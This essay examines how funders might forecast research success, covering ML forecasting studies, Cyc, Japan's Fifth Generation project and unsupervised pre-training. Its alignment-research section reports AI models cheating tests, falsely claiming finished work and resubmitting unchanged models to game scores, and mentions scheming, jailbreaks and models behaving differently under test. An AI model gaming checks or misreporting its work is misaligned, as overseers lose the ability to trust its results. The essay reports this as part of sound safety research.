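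The 77% accuracy on the full set is a much more reliable measurement, though it may not come entirely from insight into research. Published papers mostly report that the new method won, so a system could do well by recognising which description sounds like the paper's own proposal. Wen and colleagues tested for several such shortcuts. They found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea did not lead the system to choose it. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out every shortcut.

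Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, followed this up with a much smaller model and 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Their trained model got 77.1% of 869 test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without special training. But the training and test pairs came from the same years, so the model could learn which kinds of method were doing best at the time, information a funder never has about the future.

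A harder test used 705 pairs from 2024 or later and from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry. Mule and colleagues showed each pair to a model twice, once in each order, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. The best trained model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Guessing independently each time would score 25%, but tossing a coin once per pair and keeping the same answer would score 50%. The models probably had some skill on pairs they answered consistently, but too little to help much in choosing between two projects.

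The same model scored 67.5% on a version of Wen and colleagues' test set. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4% scored by the untrained GPT-4.1, but the trained system's 77% is the fairer comparison. Their model's stated reasons are also poor evidence of understanding. Its explanations often cited one idea being "more recent" as the reason it was better, although the descriptions had no dates.

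### Learning from past experiments

Records of earlier experiments improve forecasts a good deal. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 2,653 experiments that had taken about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The experiments came from nine set-ups, each with a fixed starting point, such as a small language model with a given training recipe. Each experiment changed something in the starting point, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to predict how much the change would help or hurt.

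| Test | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, records from the same set-up | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation, records from other set-ups | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The rows come from different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The second row covers five similar set-ups for the first stage of training a language model, and the forecaster saw no results from the set-up it was predicting. Better forecasts also led to better choices. When the model could run three of sixteen candidate experiments, records from the same set-up reduced the loss from missing the best experiment by 58% on average.

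Giving language models records of comparable experiments improved their predictions more than switching models did. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models on one set-up, and the worst model with records had a higher correlation (0.64) than the best model without them (0.62). Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records raised the correlation to 0.89, even with little reasoning. If the same is true of people, a funder should prefer a forecaster who has seen many comparable experiments to a cleverer one who has not.

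Records of past experiments can mislead when the new case differs in a way that matters. One set-up already used Muon, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the results, because similar changes had helped elsewhere, but the variant made them worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the size of the decline almost exactly without seeing any records, presumably because it took the existing set-up into account.

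### From experiments to whole programmes

These forecasts succeed when researchers keep most of a method fixed, change one part and measure the result soon afterwards. For example, at Bell Labs in the 1990s, Cortes and colleagues correctly forecast a larger network's error, but Jackel and Vapnik both lost their longer-range bets.

None of the studies above covers predictions of whether a whole programme will reach its goal decades later. The longest, on NIH grants, follows only the papers from single projects. Accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to these predictions, because a programme's fate also depends on the price of its inputs, its rivals and ideas that nobody has had yet. For example, a forecaster in 1995 who could rank every possible change to a neural network on the computers of the time would still have needed to know about graphics chips and ImageNet to predict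 how well neural networks would eventually work. Wang and colleagues deliberately hold all of these factors constant.

Testing directly whether forecasters can pick promising neglected programmes would be slow and would need many programmes. Suppose 5% of neglected programmes succeed, but a forecaster's picks succeed 10% of the time. The forecaster would need to pick about 150 programmes to have an 80% chance of showing that this was more than luck, and researchers would then have to wait for the outcomes. Few fields have had 150 distinct programmes, and programmes within a field are not independent cases because they share the same hardware and fashions.

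A funder can get more from experts by asking for the dated, numerical predictions that belong in a programme's written record, because nobody can check within a grant period whether an expert was right to call a programme promising. After twenty or thirty such forecasts, the funder will have some idea whose short-range judgement to trust.

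## Testing the signs on programmes that failed

The five signs are working applications, inputs that get cheaper, a failing dominant approach, confirmed predictions and a committed community. Neural networks showed all of them to some degree, so this section looks for them in programmes that attracted able people and money but still fell short. The longest-running example is Cyc, which the Stanford computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense through hand-written rules.

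### How Cyc was supposed to work

Lenat came to the idea through two earlier programs. The Automated Mathematician started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered notions such as prime numbers, then ran out of interesting things to try. EURISKO could also invent new rules of thumb, and in 1981 it helped Lenat win a tournament of simulated space battles, though he claimed 60% of the credit. Eventually it also ran out of interesting things to try. Lenat decided that people avoid this because they have a huge stock of everyday knowledge, and that someone would have to type that knowledge into a computer.

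Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, planned to begin with about 400 articles of different types from a one-volume desk encyclopedia. For each article, such as the one on coke (the fuel), they followed four main steps:

1. Encode the stated facts, for example that coke is grey and consists mostly of carbon.
2. Move each fact to the most general concept for which it holds. Nearly everything they had written about irrigation turned out to be true of transporting things in general.
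3. Add what the writer assumed the reader knew. Half a lump of coke is still coke, and nobody would make it unless it was worth more than the coal.
4. Add whatever connects one sentence to the next. "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" makes sense only if Wellington was alive and had heard the news.

Between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would then enter the other 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing the most similar existing entry. Lenat and colleagues expected this to take about 150 person-years, at one paragraph a day. They thought the work would get easier as Cyc grew, because there would be more entries to copy and more analogies to draw. They also thought machine learning had failed to scale up because it lacked such a base of knowledge. So, like neural network researchers, they had a theory of why their system needed to be big.

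### Customers, a failing rival and a loyal team

Cyc had working applications. The search company Lycos used it until 2001 to work out which meaning of a search term a user intended. US Strategic Command tried out a Cyc tool for finding weaknesses in computer networks. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the Cleveland Clinic worked with Cyc's commercial partner, Lucid, to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type requests in English, and the program was meant to show the reasoning behind its choices.

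These applications offer little evidence that success depended on the core idea. For the Cleveland Clinic, Lucid had to add medical knowledge and build a new interface, much as the builders of an ordinary expert system would have. Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc*, written as an obituary for the project, finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence. Liu also argues that its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that companies such as IBM and Oracle also offered.

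The dominant approach was failing when Cyc began. Near the start of their 1985 paper, Lenat and his co-authors quoted McCarthy's diagnosis, a lack of common sense. The diagnosis was plausible, and it supported Cyc more clearly than neural networks. A funder who relied on this sign in 1985 would have backed Cyc.

The team was loyal as well. Lenat led the project until he died in 2023, and said in 2014 that his company, Cycorp, had no debt and no outside investors. Cycorp could therefore carry on without persuading anyone except its customers. Liu says the company's secrecy and insularity made its problems worse.

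### What Cyc's main input cost

Cyc's main input was the time of skilled people. The project had used about 600 person-years and $60 million by 2002, and Liu puts the eventual totals at 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Both work out to $100,000 per person-year, so the price of this input did not fall, before adjusting for inflation.

Cyc's output per person did rise. In *The binding roots of symbolic AI*, Yuret described the project as a decade-long effort that had taken two person-centuries. By 1994 it had about a million assertions (single statements in Cyc's formal language), or 5,000 per person-year. From then until 2017 the team added some 23.5 million more in roughly 1,800 person-years, or 13,000 per person-year. These are round figures from different sources, but they suggest that output per person rose by a factor of about 2.6 between the two periods. Computing power per dollar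 was improving by that much every two or three years.

### Forecasts and results

In 1985, Lenat and colleagues took the unusual step of writing down how they would measure progress towards each goal and what they would do if they fell short. If they could not encode one article of every type within a few years, they would rethink the whole project. Each new article then required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that the number would fall and settle at about 0.1 after the first few thousand articles.

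Later forecasts were larger and vaguer. About five years in, the project's article in Communications of the ACM, *Cyc: toward programs with common sense*, described a knowledge base on the order of 100 million axioms. Lenat told the Los Angeles Times in 2002 that the project was "on the threshold of success".

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | New common-sense entries will fall to about 0.1 per article | Vocabulary grew from about 100,000 terms in 1994 to 1.5 million in 2017 |
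| 1986 | Cyc needs at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, probably twice that | About 30 million assertions and 2,000 person-years, with the goal still unmet |
| About 1990 | Cyc will have about 100 million axioms | Reached about 30% of this |
| 2002 | The project is on the threshold of success | No deadline, so nobody can score it |

The growth in vocabulary does not refute the 1985 forecast, because many of the new terms were specialised rather than common sense. The 1986 forecast is more revealing, because the project eventually received the 2,000 person-years of labour in Lenat's higher estimate. It also produced 120 times the minimum number of rules, although its assertions include many simple classifications and are not strictly comparable with rules. Supporters of neural networks in 1995 could fairly say that they had never had the inputs they needed, but Cyc got the labour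 its founder had asked for. This is stronger evidence against Cyc's core idea than a missed deadline would be.

Lenat and colleagues planned to connect Cyc to other AI programs and measure how much those programs improved. If there was no improvement, they wrote, Cyc might not have passed the "knee of the curve" yet. They did not say how many entries that would take, so they could always attribute a disappointing result to Cyc still being too small.

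### The defenders' view

Not everyone accepts that Cyc failed. Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* quotes Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, who considers Cyc the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can scale to cover significant portions of common sense. Forbus thinks Cyc can still express more kinds of thought than the billion-fact databases now common in industry. His group has used Cyc's way of representing knowledge for decades, which is good evidence that it was useful to some outsiders.

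Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) goes further, arguing that machine learning finds correlations instead of causes, needs a great deal of data and cannot explain its results, and that Cyc overcomes all three problems. This is a sales document, and listing a rival's faults does not show how well Cyc performs.

Other defenders mainly support the goal. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees wholeheartedly that an AI needs a lot of knowledge of the world, but treats how to encode and use it as a separate question. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, write that the aim of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc persists. The paper's 32 authors are a sign of continuing interest, but they are not an independent group, since Forbus is one of them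 and at least two others had written papers on Cyc with Lenat.

When Cyc was about ten years old, Yuret called its goal respectable but its methodology inadequate. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* quotes Marcus, who wrote a paper with Lenat shortly before Lenat's death: "He never completely succeeded. But he showed us at least part of the way."

A defender could also reply that Cyc never reached the 100 million axioms of the 1990 article. At the project's average cost of just under $7 per assertion, the remaining 70 million would cost about $470 million, which a large technology company could afford. Nobody knows how much they would improve Cyc, because no published curve relates the number of assertions to performance on a fixed task. Language models trained on ordinary text can now make many of the everyday inferences that Lenat wanted from Cyc. They have overtaken the programme, so probably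 nobody will pay to find out whether it was only unfinished.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The project spent ten years and roughly $400 million trying to build computers that would reason by logic on many processors at once. Its planners hoped the machines would eventually hold conversations, translate languages and give expert advice.

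The project's hardware target was 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second, and its largest prototypes reached roughly the lower figure. But nobody had shown that faster inference would produce better conversation or translation, so the engineers could meet the target without getting much closer to the project's purpose.

Cheaper computing turned out to hurt the project. Ordinary processors, which sold in large numbers, improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy a specialised logic machine. When the ministry offered the software free to anyone in 1992, few people outside the project adopted it.

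The Fifth Generation project had a national budget, a central institute and engineers on loan from Japan's largest electronics companies, so it did not rely on a shrinking band of believers. It alarmed American firms enough that they set up a research consortium, which hired Lenat and paid for Cyc's first decade. Cyc and the Fifth Generation project are therefore not fully independent failures.

### Unsupervised pre-training

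Unsupervised pre-training is a harder test, because it was an idea inside the neural network revival. The procedure that Hinton's group proposed in 2006 for finding starting weights had four steps:

1. Train the first layer on unlabelled examples until its features capture enough information to reconstruct them.
2. Keep those weights fixed and train the second layer in the same way on the first layer's output.
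3. Repeat for each remaining layer.
4. Add an output layer and adjust the whole network by backpropagation, using labelled examples.

In 2010, pre-training neural networks on unlabelled data looked very promising. Unlabelled images and recordings were plentiful, and computing power was getting cheaper. Pre-trained networks were beating shallow ones on public benchmarks, as the idea's supporters had predicted. Those supporters included the most respected people in the field.

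Image recognition researchers largely dropped pre-training within about six years. Cireşan and colleagues had already trained networks to recognise handwritten digits without it. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio tested networks of "rectifier" neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. With plenty of labelled examples, these networks gave their best results without pre-training. AlexNet, in 2012, did not use it either.

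The earlier benchmark results were genuine, but supporters had credited them to the wrong part of the method. A pre-trained deep network differed from a shallow one in both depth and starting weights. To find out which mattered, researchers had to compare it with an equally deep network that started from sensible random weights and got enough training. When Microsoft's speech researchers did this, they found that pre-training accounted for little of the gain.

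Whether this counts as a failure also depends on how one states the core idea. The layer-by-layer procedure was a dead end for recognising images, although pre-training still helped when labelled examples were scarce. The broader idea of learning from unlabelled data became central to AI. Modern language models begin by learning to predict the next word in unlabelled text, but all their layers are trained together.

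### Comparing the programmes

The comparison needs a date for each programme. For Cyc, the table uses 2002, when it had customers and its founder was at his most confident. The other dates are the year of Jackel and Vapnik's bet, the end of the Japanese project's original ten-year term, and a year when pre-training was still popular.

| Sign | Neural networks, 1995 | Cyc, 2002 | Fifth Generation, 1992 | Unsupervised pre-training, 2010 |
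|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working application | Yes | Yes | Mostly prototypes | Yes, in speech |
| Main input getting cheaper | Yes | Barely | Yes, but rivals gained more | Yes |
| Rival approach failing | Partly | Yes | No | Apparently |
| New predictions confirmed | Some | Few | Hardware speed only | Yes |
| Committed community | Yes | Yes | Yes, while funded | Yes |
| Measured learning curve | Yes, for digits | No | No | Yes |
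| Open tests set by outsiders | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Neural networks and Cyc both had customers, a failing rival and a committed community. If anything, the evidence of a failing rival was stronger for Cyc. Someone who judged by these three signs would have rated Cyc in 2002 at least as highly as neural networks in 1995.

A narrower hypothesis is that successful programmes have a measured learning curve, an input whose price is falling, and open tests set by outsiders. This fits Cyc, which had only a modest fall in the cost per assertion. Cycorp reported the number of its rules, which measures input. From 2002 it released part of the knowledge base for others to use, but by Liu's account Cyc never competed on public benchmarks. The hypothesis also fits the Fifth Generation project, which measured the speed of its machines but not how that speed affected the tasks people cared about.

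Unsupervised pre-training is a counterexample to the hypothesis. It had all three features, and its open tests were better than those available in 1995. A benchmark score can rise because the whole system is improving, even when the part people credit contributes little. The hypothesis therefore needs another condition, that researchers have removed or replaced that part and measured the difference. Bell Labs had not fully met this condition in 1995 either, since nobody had tried a support vector machine in the check reader.

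The three features did limit the time and money lost when pre-training failed. Researchers could run the missing comparison in days or weeks on data they already had, and they changed their minds within a few years. Cyc's supporters had no such test and continued for four decades. For a funder, this may be the best reason to prefer programmes with learning curves and open tests. Such programmes can still fail, but they are much less likely to use up money for decades before anyone notices.

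### Combining the signs for neural networks in 1995

The odds form of Bayes' rule can turn these judgements into a rough estimate for 1995. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that one comparable programme in twenty succeeds, so the prior odds are 1 to 19, and that the signs have these likelihood ratios:

- 2 for working applications such as digit readers
- 3 for a measured learning curve together with an input whose price is falling
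- 1.2 for a committed community whose results outsiders can reproduce

The other two signs count as 1 and change nothing. Expert systems were in trouble, but this helped every learning method equally. The record of predictions was mixed, and its best entry, the 1993 forecast of a larger network's error, already counts towards the learning curve. If the three signs are independent, the posterior odds are

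$$\frac{1}{19}\times 2\times 3\times 1.2\approx 0.38,$$

which is a probability of about 27%.

But the signs were not independent. Much of the evidence for both applications and learning curves came from one group at Bell Labs, working with one family of networks on one task. A laboratory that is building a digit reader to sell will collect a large database of digits, and that database also lets it draw a learning curve. The correct way to combine two signs $E_1$ and $E_2$ is

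$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid S)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid F)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid S)}{P(E_1\mid F)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid S,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid F,E_1)},$$

where $S$ is success and $F$ is failure. The last fraction compares only programmes that already have $E_1$. Suppose that among programmes with a working application, a learning curve is 1.5 times as common in those that succeed. The two signs together are then worth 2 × 1.5, or 3, instead of 6. The posterior odds fall to about 0.19 and the probability to about 16%.

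The starting odds matter at least as much as this correction.

| Chance before seeing the signs | Signs independent | First two signs share a source |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 7% |
| 5% | 27% | 16% |
| 10% | 44% | 29% |

Neural networks also had successes outside Bell Labs, such as detecting card fraud, so 3 may be too low a value for the first two signs. With a starting chance of 5%, a fair estimate on these assumptions is between 16% and 27%.

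### How few cases the ratios rest on

The comparison contains one success and three failures, far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to avoid overconfidence with small samples, estimates the frequency of a feature seen in $k$ of $n$ cases as $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If a sign appears in the one success and in none of the three failures, its estimated frequency is 2/3 among successes and 1/5 among failures. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 3.3, even though the sign separates the cases perfectly.

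Pre-training also had learning curves but failed, so they are not a perfect sign. Their ratio under this rule is 2/3 divided by 2/5, or about 1.7. Working applications appeared in two of the failures, which gives a ratio of 1.1. If these ratios replace 3 and 2, and the community's ratio stays at 1.2, the estimate for 1995 drops to about 10%, even if the signs are independent.

The cases are also a poor sample. All four are famous, and most of the signs came from the history of neural networks, so that programme's high score does not test them. Among the failures, Cyc and the Fifth Generation project began with generous funding and were not neglected at the time, while pre-training was one technique within a larger programme. A proper estimate would need dozens of neglected programmes, chosen without regard to how they ended and scored by people who did not know the outcome.

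These weaknesses would matter less for the decision to fund a programme than for the estimate of its chances. In the earlier example, a programme worth 100 units and costing 2 deserved support at a 5% chance of success, so it would also deserve support at 10%, 16% or 27%. A funder in 1995 could therefore have justified a modest grant for neural networks without knowing which figure was right. The exact figure would have mattered to someone deciding whether to move half of a field's budget, and four cases are too few to support that decision.

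## Why alignment research gets weaker feedback

Good feedback consists of test results that quickly and reliably show researchers whether a change brought them closer to their goal. Neural network researchers had it even in the years when conferences rejected their papers. When unsupervised pre-training failed, for example, they lost little because they could soon run the comparison that exposed the failure. Alignment researchers have good feedback on some faults in current AI models, but they have much less evidence about whether their methods will work on more capable systems.

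### Four advantages of digit recognition

In the 1990s, researchers could test a digit-reading network on held-out examples, give it a score that anyone could compute, and repeat the test with little effort after each change. The test also closely resembled the goal, since banks wanted machines that could read people's handwriting.

Alignment researchers can also use held-out tests, for example by training a model to stop lying under pressure in some situations and then testing it in others. But they can't test a system that nobody has built yet, and the systems that worry them most may differ from every model they can test.

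Public benchmarks measure many known faults in AI models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. No comparable benchmark measures whether a new system as a whole is safe to release.

Repeating an experiment can take less time than it did at Bell Labs. LeNet 5 took 20 days to train, while Chen and colleagues could test a remedy on a small language model by training it for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. But they warn that harder faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them. If so, alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

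Alignment research gets weaker feedback mainly because its tests resemble its goal less closely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that capability researchers can usually measure the property they want. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed system will take harmful actions that its developers did not intend, and they can't safely release a dangerous system to find out. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how relevant the results are.

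### How a good result can mislead

If a model behaves well after researchers apply a remedy, the remedy may have worked, or the model may never have had the fault. Researchers can find out which by testing an untreated copy of the model if the fault is common, but if it is rare, the untreated copy may behave well too. For example, an untreated model that would do something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without incident. It would take about 30,000 test tasks to reduce that chance to 5%.

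Researchers can raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure. When Chen and colleagues optimised a model for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Combined results can also be much weaker evidence than they appear if they share a mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute imagine this happening with ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

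Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose each paper reports a test that a safe model is twice as likely to pass as a scheming one. If the tests are independent, ten passes have a likelihood ratio of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, in favour of safety. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption with a 20% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model passes as easily as a safe one. The ratio is then

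$$\frac{1}{0.8\times\frac{1}{1024}+0.2}\approx 5.$$

If the chance of scheming was 10% beforehand, it falls to about 2%, not 0.01%. More papers that share the assumption can't raise the likelihood ratio above 5.

In most sciences, researchers eventually correct such errors by trying again. Neural network researchers who failed at chess and Go in the 1990s could try again twenty years later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their mistake did little harm. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overconfident verdict on an advanced AI system could lead its developers to release it before anyone found the error.

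### Faults that researchers can already test

Alignment researchers can still do plenty of work on current models. One method is to train a model to have a known fault and then test remedies on it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists study. Because they put the fault there themselves, they can tell whether a remedy removed it or it was never there. They still have to judge whether the remedy would work as well on a fault that arose by itself.

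Models also have unintended faults. Bowkis and colleagues cite two cases that the models' developers reported in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Researchers can measure such behaviour, change the training and measure it again.

AI agents can now do part of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced several faults, including political bias and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Anthropic has reported that its agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one.

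### The August 2026 study

Chen and colleagues tested automated alignment research on ten faults, among them deception, sycophancy, power seeking and inventing facts. For each fault they chose a small open model with a few billion adjustable values and three to five benchmarks. The process had four steps:

1. Four AI agents surveyed the published methods.
2. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
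3. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and used them to plan the next attempt.

On each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s_{b,0}}{1-s_{b,0}},$$

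where $s_{b,0}$ is the untreated model's result, $s_b$ is the treated model's, and 1 is perfect. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which punishes uneven progress. If a method achieves 80%, 80% and 5% on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is only 32%. If it achieves nothing on one of them, the overall score is zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

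| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks the agents worked on | Improved for all ten faults |
| A held-out benchmark for each fault | Better than the untreated model for all ten |
| Simulated conversations of up to five turns | Better for almost every fault and length |
| The same methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Held-out gains remained |

The conversations came from Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods before running the Petri audits and trying larger models. The Petri conversations are the cleanest test in the table because their results were not used to choose which methods to test.

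Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each proposing remedies for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, compared with 20% for the human researchers. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and luck inflated the agents' result because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The results may be better evidence of the value of feedback than of who has better ideas.

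The agents mostly extended the dominant methods. Of their proposals on sycophancy, 98% used one technique, which built on a well-known earlier paper. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did much better in Petri audits for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Good feedback makes a novel method easy to test, but someone still has to propose it.

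Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. They add that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores could tamper with the scoring itself.

The study offers only limited evidence about more capable systems. In its closest test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result was a Petri score of 65% using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had used Petri audits to choose its best attempt. Chen and colleagues also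 did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If a future system develops a fault that nobody has written a benchmark for, agents of this kind will have no score to improve.

### Empirical and conceptual research

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes fields by how people evaluate work in them. He calls fields with a clear number to improve "number go up" domains. The August study turned ten alignment problems into work of this type.

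Much other alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science. Researchers have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can test their interpretation with another experiment. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work, thanks to experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof.

People have to judge conceptual research without either check. They can think and argue about an idea, but they never get to see the answer. In alignment, such research includes clarifying what an agent is, identifying new threats, and planning for systems that do not yet exist. Carlsmith thinks people are worse at judging this kind of work, since disagreements in philosophy and futurism tend to persist. Agent foundations is largely conceptual. Provable safety can use formal checks, but a valid proof does not show that its assumptions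 describe a real system.

People can evaluate research directly or evaluate the process that produced it. A reader of a string theory textbook can check its equations or ask who wrote it. If nobody can check a conceptual argument directly, people can still ask how reliable its author, human or AI, has been on questions with known answers. They can also break the argument into smaller claims, or have two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller claims will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods do not combine correlated, uncertain answers well.

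Conceptual work can become empirical. In 2018, researchers proposed using debates between AI systems to help human judges, before they had models good enough to test the idea properly. Neural networks were in a similar position in 1995, though they lacked data and computing power rather than a capable AI system to test. An observer can ask such a proposal's supporters how capable the system would have to be and what result they expect.

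Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good at alignment research as the best human experts without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Those systems could then help with the conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried, because training an AI to win human approval favours the errors that human reviewers miss. Who is right depends on whether good performance on checkable research predicts good performance on research that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying this by giving an AI research problems that people have already solved but whose solutions it has not seen.

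### Whether arguments can replace tests

Physicists face a similar difficulty with string theory, which describes matter as tiny strings in extra dimensions. Many of them have trusted it for decades without experimental confirmation. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, defends three grounds for trusting an untested theory:

- **No alternatives:** scientists have searched hard for a rival theory and found none.
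- **Past success:** similar theories in the field have tended to pass their tests.
- **Unexpected links:** a theory designed to solve one problem turns out to explain others.

Dawid treats all three as evidence that few possible theories fit what is already known. The fewer there are, the more likely the one scientists have found is right. But a search may also fail because the searchers were not clever or diligent enough. Suppose the chance that no serious alternative exists starts at 10%. If the search had a 10% chance of missing an existing alternative, finding nothing raises that starting figure to 53%. If the search had an 80% chance of missing one, finding nothing raises it only to 12%.

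Dawid therefore thinks no single ground is enough. A record of past success can show that scientists in the field are good at finding the right theory, which makes a failed search for alternatives more informative. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) repeats the requirement that at least two of the three grounds hold. Dawid's best example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists trusted before they found the Higgs boson in 2012. He accepts that such arguments have never been conclusive in any science.

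Several physicists object even to this limited role. Ellis and Silk (*Defend the integrity of physics*, 2014) reply that we cannot know there are no alternatives, and that experiments have refuted many beautiful theories. Rovelli (*The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, 2016) adds that any theory lacks alternatives if one makes suitable assumptions. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, also call their theory the only game in town. Rovelli lists failed predictions by string theorists, including new particles that the Large Hadron Collider did not find.

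Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, considers the claim of "no alternatives" a restatement of a consensus that scientists reached for other reasons. He objects that the argument from past success needs a success rate, which requires counting the theories that had the same virtues and failed. The same requirement applies to any sign of a promising programme.

One reply, from a defence of Dawid's position in the science review Inference, is that scientists already rely on such arguments when they interpret experiments. To decide how strongly a result supports a theory, they have to estimate whether a theory nobody has thought of would explain it equally well. This is a good reason to give the arguments some weight, but how much depends on the field's record.

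Alignment theory does poorly on the first two grounds. Its researchers have many rival agendas and disagree about which work is good, so nobody can claim that a long search has found only one viable theory. The field is also young and has few experts, so even a failed search for alternatives would be weak evidence that none exist. The argument from past success requires a group of similar theories that researchers later tested on systems of the relevant kind. Alignment theorists have correctly anticipated some faults in current models, but nobody can calculate their success rate without a count of their failed predictions.

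Unexpected links are more promising, because a young field can produce them. If researchers developed a theory of agency to solve a puzzle about decisions, and it then explained some behaviour of trained models that they had not considered, that would be evidence for the theory. Dawid warns, however, that the link may come from a connection between the two problems rather than from the theory.

Dawid also distinguishes fundamental physics, where a probable theory is valuable knowledge in itself, from medical research, where people want a cure that has been tested enough to use. Alignment is closer to medicine in this respect. Good arguments can justify funding an untested alignment theory, but they are a poor substitute for tests when a company is deciding whether to release a system that depends on that theory.

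## Judging agent foundations

Agent foundations researchers think nobody yet understands agents (systems that pursue goals) well enough to make a very capable one safe. They argue that without a better theory of agency, alignment methods may pass every test and then fail in ways nobody can foresee. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, described the plan in 2025. Researchers would first work out what agents are and what it means for one to be aligned, whatever it is made of. They would then prove what is impossible and what is necessary, and use those proofs to design systems that stay safe even when they examine and change themselves.

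Agent foundations researchers publish mostly on the discussion forum LessWrong. The introduction to LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* states only that "some believe" alignment requires this work, while others prefer methods closer to current practice.

### Logical induction

Probability theory describes how to be uncertain about a coin toss but not about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, that fact follows logically from any other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the rules of probability, whatever follows from a statement is at least as probable as the statement. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, but someone who has not computed the digit should give 7 a probability of about 10%.

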